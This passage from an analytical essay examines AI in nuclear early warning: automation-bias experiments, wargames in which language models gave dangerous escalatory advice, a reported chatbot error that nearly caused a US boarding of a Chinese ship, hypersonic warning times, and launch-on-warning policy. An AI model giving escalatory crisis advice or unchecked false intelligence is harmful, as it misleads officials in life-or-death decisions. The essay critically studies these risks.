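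This is close to the danger that Bläsius describes, but it is not a false alarm, because the opponent saw a real action and had to guess the intention behind it. Payne's games therefore don't test whether a model can recognise a mistaken report of an attack. They do show that the three models he used, which newer ones have since replaced, can give dangerous advice once a crisis has started. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

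### How people treat a machine's answer

If people keep the final decision, much of the danger depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI trusted it slightly too little. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

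The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a warning crew. The pattern is still worrying because officials above the crew, including the head of state, may know just enough about AI to trust it too much, even if the crew knows its own system well.

Military accidents suggest that trained operators aren't immune either. Messmer points out that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although it had human operators. She also cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, lacked the time to verify its recommendations. Patriot is probably the closest of these examples to early warning, since its crews also have to judge very quickly whether something on a radar is an incoming missile. Unlike in Iran, where people expecting an attack made the mistake themselves,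 the machine contributed to the Patriot mistakes and its operators did not stop them.

The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how far a machine's error can spread when there is more time. The document circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the cargo.

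Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation and discovered that the analyst had used AI. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

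CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If the account is right, it supports both sides. Everyone who handled the report missed the error until shortly before the boarding, even though, as Biddle stresses, people were directly supervising the work. People were then able to catch it because a ship moves slowly and somebody could go back to the original evidence, but an official facing a missile alarm may have neither advantage.

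### Whether the last human can still correct the machine

AI could make false alarms rarer but each one more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and the people who assess it reject nine out of ten. One false alarm then gets through every 100 years on average. Now suppose AI halves the number of false alarms, but people trust the new system more and reject only half of them. One then gets through every 40 years. The AI would have to cut false alarms to one every 50 years to bring the risk back to its original level.

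If people still rejected nine out of ten false alarms, the same AI would reduce the danger, and one false alarm would get through every 200 years. Messmer hopes for roughly this outcome, and more time to decide might even raise the share that people reject. None of the studies measured that share for a real warning system, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

The incidents suggest that to correct a false alarm, people need a fact that the machine has not used, as Petrov and the officers at Thule had. Designers of new systems are trying to feed in as many such facts as possible. The Pentagon's planned threat-assessment program, for example, would merge sensor data with intelligence reports. This may well improve the machine's answer, but it also leaves people with less independent knowledge to check it against. If an intelligence report is wrong, an official who consults the same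 report will seem to find confirmation.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI may create false confidence in the information reaching leaders. It recommends that governments examine conventional sensors and intelligence as well as the nuclear command system. A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch order would not cover most of these systems.

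Singer expects leaders to follow their own judgement when a machine's advice contradicts it. That is plausible when they are deciding whether to go to war. During an alarm, though, a leader first has to know whether any missiles are coming, and the machine may be the only source of that information. According to Bläsius, a person in that position usually has no real choice.

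## Whether faster missiles force a decision within minutes

An official who has only a machine's answer to go on would be safer waiting for other evidence, but Bläsius thinks there is less and less time to wait. Bläsius and Siekmann write that hypersonic missiles and other new weapons shorten the warning time, while more sensors produce more data to assess. They therefore expect computers to take over more of the work.

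Bläsius also blames the end of the INF Treaty for the new arms race. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile.

A new missile can shorten warning time by flying faster, being launched closer to its target, or staying hidden from radar longer. Bläsius and Siekmann don't separate these effects when they discuss warning time, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

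### How long the missiles take

A hypersonic glider launches on top of an ordinary ballistic missile. Soon after the engines burn out, it drops back into the atmosphere and glides at an altitude of 40 to 50 km, where it can steer. An ordinary warhead coasts through space on a high arc. *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Fetter, Thies and Mizin, 2024), a brief for the Hamburg-based arms-control project Deep Cuts Commission, compares the two and is the source of the first four times below.

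| Missile | Distance | Launch to impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 8,500 km | 31 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 8,500 km | 28 minutes |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 6,000 km | 25 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 6,000 km | 19 minutes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | 3,000 km | about 15–17 minutes |
| Ballistic missile based near its target | 2,000 km | about 12–14 minutes |

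The last two times are rough calculations for the path that needs the least energy, and the distances are only examples. (The same calculation comes out about two minutes below the published times for 6,000 and 8,500 km, partly because it ignores how long the engines burn. The table therefore allows up to two extra minutes.)

The glider's speed gains an attacker three to six minutes. But a ballistic missile fired on a flatter path than usual would deliver its warhead two to four minutes before the glider arrived. Fetter and colleagues point out that nuclear states have long had to take such flat trajectories into account. In 2019, General John Hyten told the US Senate that a hypersonic weapon might need only half the 30 minutes of a ballistic missile, or even less, "depending on where it is launched from". The launch location probably explains most of the difference between his estimate and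 the gain of three to six minutes.

Shorter distances support Bläsius's argument much better. Over short distances, a ballistic missile's flight time is roughly √(2d/g), where d is the distance and g the acceleration due to gravity, so a missile at a quarter of the distance needs about half the time. Thies (2022), in *Hyperschallwaffen in Europa* ("Hypersonic weapons in Europe"), writes that new medium-range weapons will reach targets several thousand kilometres away "within a few minutes". This slightly understates the time, since a missile flying at ten times the speed of sound needs about 11 minutes to cover 2,000 km, but that still gives a chain of officials and a head of state very little time to decide.

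The INF Treaty covered only missiles launched from the ground. Submarines could already come close, so the treaty's end worsened an existing danger. It also exposed Russia more than the United States. Berlin is about 1,600 km from Moscow, while most of the United States is out of reach of intermediate-range missiles on Russian soil. The American hypersonic weapons that Thies lists are all conventional, but a Russian officer watching one approach could not be sure of that. In December 2022, Vladimir Putin said that Russia launches hundreds of missiles when its early-warning system receives a signal of an attack. Outsiders don't know whether Russia requires its radars to confirm what its satellites report, so the country more exposed to nearby missiles may also have the looser rule for launching.

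### What happens to the second sensor

The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles during an attack, but current doctrine allows this only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Fetter and colleagues analyze a hypothetical attack from the Russian base at Dombarovsky on the missile silos at Minot, North Dakota.

| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
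| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar at Thule detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last moment for the president's order | 23 | 20 |
| Impact | 32 | 29 |
| **Time left to decide after radar detection** | **14** | **2** |

The glider cuts the president's time from 14 minutes to two. Only three of the 12 lost minutes are due to its earlier arrival. The other nine are due to its low flight, which hides it behind the horizon for longer. This route is the most favourable for the radar because it passes almost directly overhead, so the president might have even less time on other routes.

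The result is probably the strongest technical support for Bläsius's premise, and it is particularly relevant to false alarms. Suppose a satellite mistakes sunlight for a missile launch. If the enemy has only ballistic missiles, officials can start to doubt the alarm after about nine minutes, because radar should have detected something by then. If the enemy has gliders, an empty radar screen gives them little reason to doubt it until minute 18, two minutes before the deadline.

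The time to decide may be longer than two minutes, though, because the president could have known about the launch since minute 1. Counted from the satellite report, the president has 22 minutes for a ballistic warhead and 19 for a glider. Fetter and colleagues note that an attacker would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most of the 400 American silos. If a satellite reports hundreds of launches from a country with only a few gliders, most of the weapons must be ballistic, and an empty radar screen is again strong evidence of a false alarm.

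If Russia or China built hundreds of gliders, the United States might drop the radar requirement and rely on two satellite systems, one to detect the launch and another to track the hot glider through the atmosphere. That would recover most of the lost time. It might also increase the risk that a single cause produces false readings in both systems, since both would measure infrared heat. I think a continuous track across half the globe would be much better evidence than a flash at the launch site, but it would be less independent of the launch detection than radar is.

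Thies adds that the loss of reaction time affects states that depend on ground-based radars, so a country without warning satellites would be affected most. Slower missiles can also leave little warning. Ordinary cruise missiles can take more than an hour to arrive, but early-warning systems detect them a few minutes before impact at best.

Gliders also make an alarm harder to interpret. Computers can calculate where a ballistic warhead will land, but a glider can change course, so its target remains unclear. A government might believe that a glider aimed at an airfield was heading for its nuclear command post, and fire before it lost the ability to. It might also fear for its warning radars and strike back to prevent a second wave. Better software would be of limited help, because sensors cannot detect a turn the glider has not yet made.

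Gliders give a state that has them less reason to launch early, which counts against Bläsius's argument. The main American defences against long-range missiles can't hit anything below about 100 km, so gliders pass underneath them. A state with gliders can be more confident that its retaliation would get through. Fetter and colleagues conclude that much of the alarm about these weapons is unwarranted, and do not expect them to make nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack.

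It is less certain that shorter times lead to automation. They give states a reason to automate, but states still have a choice. Lowther and McGiffin argued for an automatic response because leaders had lost minutes in which to decide. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, suggests that states might respond to new threats by adopting launch on warning or by letting field commanders decide on nuclear use. Its authors add that time pressure makes people rely on mental shortcuts. But they also expect surveillance from space to give officials more time, and the United States is developing new tracking satellites.

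### Whether a state that can retaliate needs to hurry

These minutes would not matter to a government that had firmly decided to wait for an explosion, but it might not keep to that decision. In February 2022, Staack and colleagues listed four motives that could each tempt a leader to fire without waiting, including the ease of an immediate strike and the wish to give the order in person.

Preparation can weaken some of these motives. Submarines at sea make a delayed strike more reliable, and clear rules of succession ensure that someone can order it if the leader is dead. But hardware will not calm a leader who expects an attack or is already considering using nuclear weapons.

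Staack and colleagues think that such a position can arise gradually. Russian strategy papers allow nuclear use when the existence of the state is at stake, and Staack and colleagues argue that economic pressure could threaten it as well as military defeat. Damage to a country can be anything from slight to total, so its leader has wide discretion in deciding when its existence is at stake. Bläsius finds the same vagueness in sensor data. If nuclear powers were already at war with each other, officials would find almost any missile alarm plausible.

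The war in Ukraine has provided some evidence against the most pessimistic view. According to the introduction to the 2026 essays, the use of cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles there had not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. This is reassuring about the weapons themselves but less so about false alarms, because the three authors worried most about direct fighting between NATO and Russia, which had not occurred.

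The best argument for launch on warning is that it could deter a surprise attack on silo-based missiles. An enemy that knew the United States would always wait could hope to destroy these missiles on the ground, but an attack makes little sense if the silos may already be empty. The option could deter an enemy even if no president ever used it, as long as the enemy couldn't rule out its use. A president who has the option can still choose to wait.

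I find this argument serious but not sufficient for a country with missile submarines. An enemy that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from the sea, so the option adds only a little deterrence. Keeping it usable requires missiles ready to fire and procedures for firing them within minutes, and these make a false alarm so dangerous. The argument is stronger for a state whose submarines are few or easy to find.

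In a paper for the Canadian Pugwash Group, the physician Alan Phillips argues that giving up launch on warning would reduce the risk of a purely accidental nuclear war almost to zero. Officials would know within about half an hour that a ballistic missile warning was false, because nothing would have exploded. Waiting would help less if a real conventional missile landed near a nuclear base and officials misread the attack's purpose.

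According to the National Security Archive (2019), launch on warning has been a feature of US strategy since the late 1970s, and successive administrations have kept a prompt-launch approach despite frequent criticism, some of it from insiders. Von Hippel (2021) recounts in *Biden should end the launch-on-warning option* that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both came into office proposing to take silo-based missiles off high alert. Bush did not act, and Obama backed down when Strategic Command objected.

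### What Bläsius would change

An article by bidt that closely follows Bläsius and Siekmann's reasoning lists four remedies: no automatic decisions on nuclear use, agreements to reduce arsenals and alert levels, better exchange of information about early warning, and more trust and communication between nuclear powers.

**Lower alert levels** would do the most to prevent launch on warning. If crews stored warheads apart from their missiles, for example, nobody could fire within 20 minutes, however convincing the alarm. But a state might put the warheads back in a crisis, and its enemy could mistake this for preparation for an attack.

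**Shared warning data** could give people the outside information they need to reject a false alarm. With a direct link between warning centres, the Russian radar operators in 1995 might have learned that they were tracking a Norwegian research rocket.

In 2022, Staack and colleagues considered **crisis communication** the most urgent step, especially between the American and Russian military leaderships. They credit General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, with averting the danger of an accidental nuclear conflict by staying in contact with his Chinese counterpart during the handover from Trump to Biden. Nobody can know what would have happened without those contacts, but they took little effort.

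Arms reductions could limit the consequences of false alarms, though they would not make them rarer. Bläsius and Siekmann expect a state to answer a reported mass attack with many weapons of its own, which could cause a nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness.

The ban on automatic decisions is the most popular of these remedies, and Bläsius thinks it is necessary. He and Siekmann note that the German public largely agrees that machines must not decide to kill people, and they want the same principle to apply to nuclear alarms. But they don't think the ban is enough, because a person who can't check the alarm in time has little real choice.

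Their deeper objection is that the survival of humanity must not depend on the decision of a single human or a machine. They therefore call it "fundamentally intolerable" to use early-warning systems for a counterattack before impact, whoever decides. This objection is moral as well as technical, so neither excellent human judgement nor a more accurate detector would remove it.

### How far the promises go

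By this standard, official promises address only a small part of the problem. Neither the American pledge of 2022 nor the joint statement by Biden and Xi rules out a human decision to launch on warning.

US law has a similar gap. The 2023 bill to deny money for autonomous nuclear launches did not become law. In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement is weaker than a spending ban and does little to address the quality of the warning on which the president acts.

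A declaration from July 2026 comes much closer to Bläsius's position. Nobel laureates, scientists, and religious and former political leaders signed it in Rome after two days of talks at Castel Gandolfo, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). In the declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), they reject any automated final decision to launch. Like Bläsius, they object to launch-on-warning as well as to automation, and they want states to "lower alert levels; extend decision time; move away from launch-on-warning".

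Their proposed treaty on AI is vaguer. It would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and governments could argue for years about what counts as reckless. They could disagree, for example, about a program that sorts radar signals, which may look harmless even though its mistakes could reach a president within minutes.

According to Kathpress' *"Römische Friedenserklärung" zu KI und Atomwaffen unterzeichnet* (2026), Cardinal Baldassare Reina said at the signing that no machine, algorithm or autonomous system may make decisions on which humanity's survival depends. Bläsius would agree and add that no single person should make them either. The declaration does not bind any government, so its value depends on whether it persuades any of them.

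### Whether anyone could check compliance

Bläsius doubts that states could enforce limits on military AI. In a passage of his 2026 book that Marischka quotes, he writes that agreements and checks are hardly possible because people can copy software as often as they like and distribute it in encrypted form, and because learning systems keep changing. He also thinks states can barely control what private companies develop or export.

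A partial solution from arms-control research is to limit the missiles instead of the software. Fetter and colleagues describe how states could use methods from earlier treaties to check limits on gliders. States could exchange data on where their launchers are and how many missiles each can carry, let inspectors visit the bases, and give launchers visible markings. The United States once fitted its nuclear-capable B-52 bombers with fins that satellites could photograph, so that Russia could tell them apart from conventional bombers.

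These methods would not reveal whether an algorithm had influenced a warning, so they do little to resolve Bläsius's doubt about AI. They could help with numbers and locations, which affect how much time a government has. Even this needs political agreement, and in 2024 Fetter and colleagues called the prospects dim.

Giving up launch on warning depends less on verification. A state that decides to wait protects itself and everyone else from its own false alarms immediately, whether or not its rivals do the same. It would still have to trust the forces that would survive a first strike to deter one, but it would not need to inspect anyone's software.
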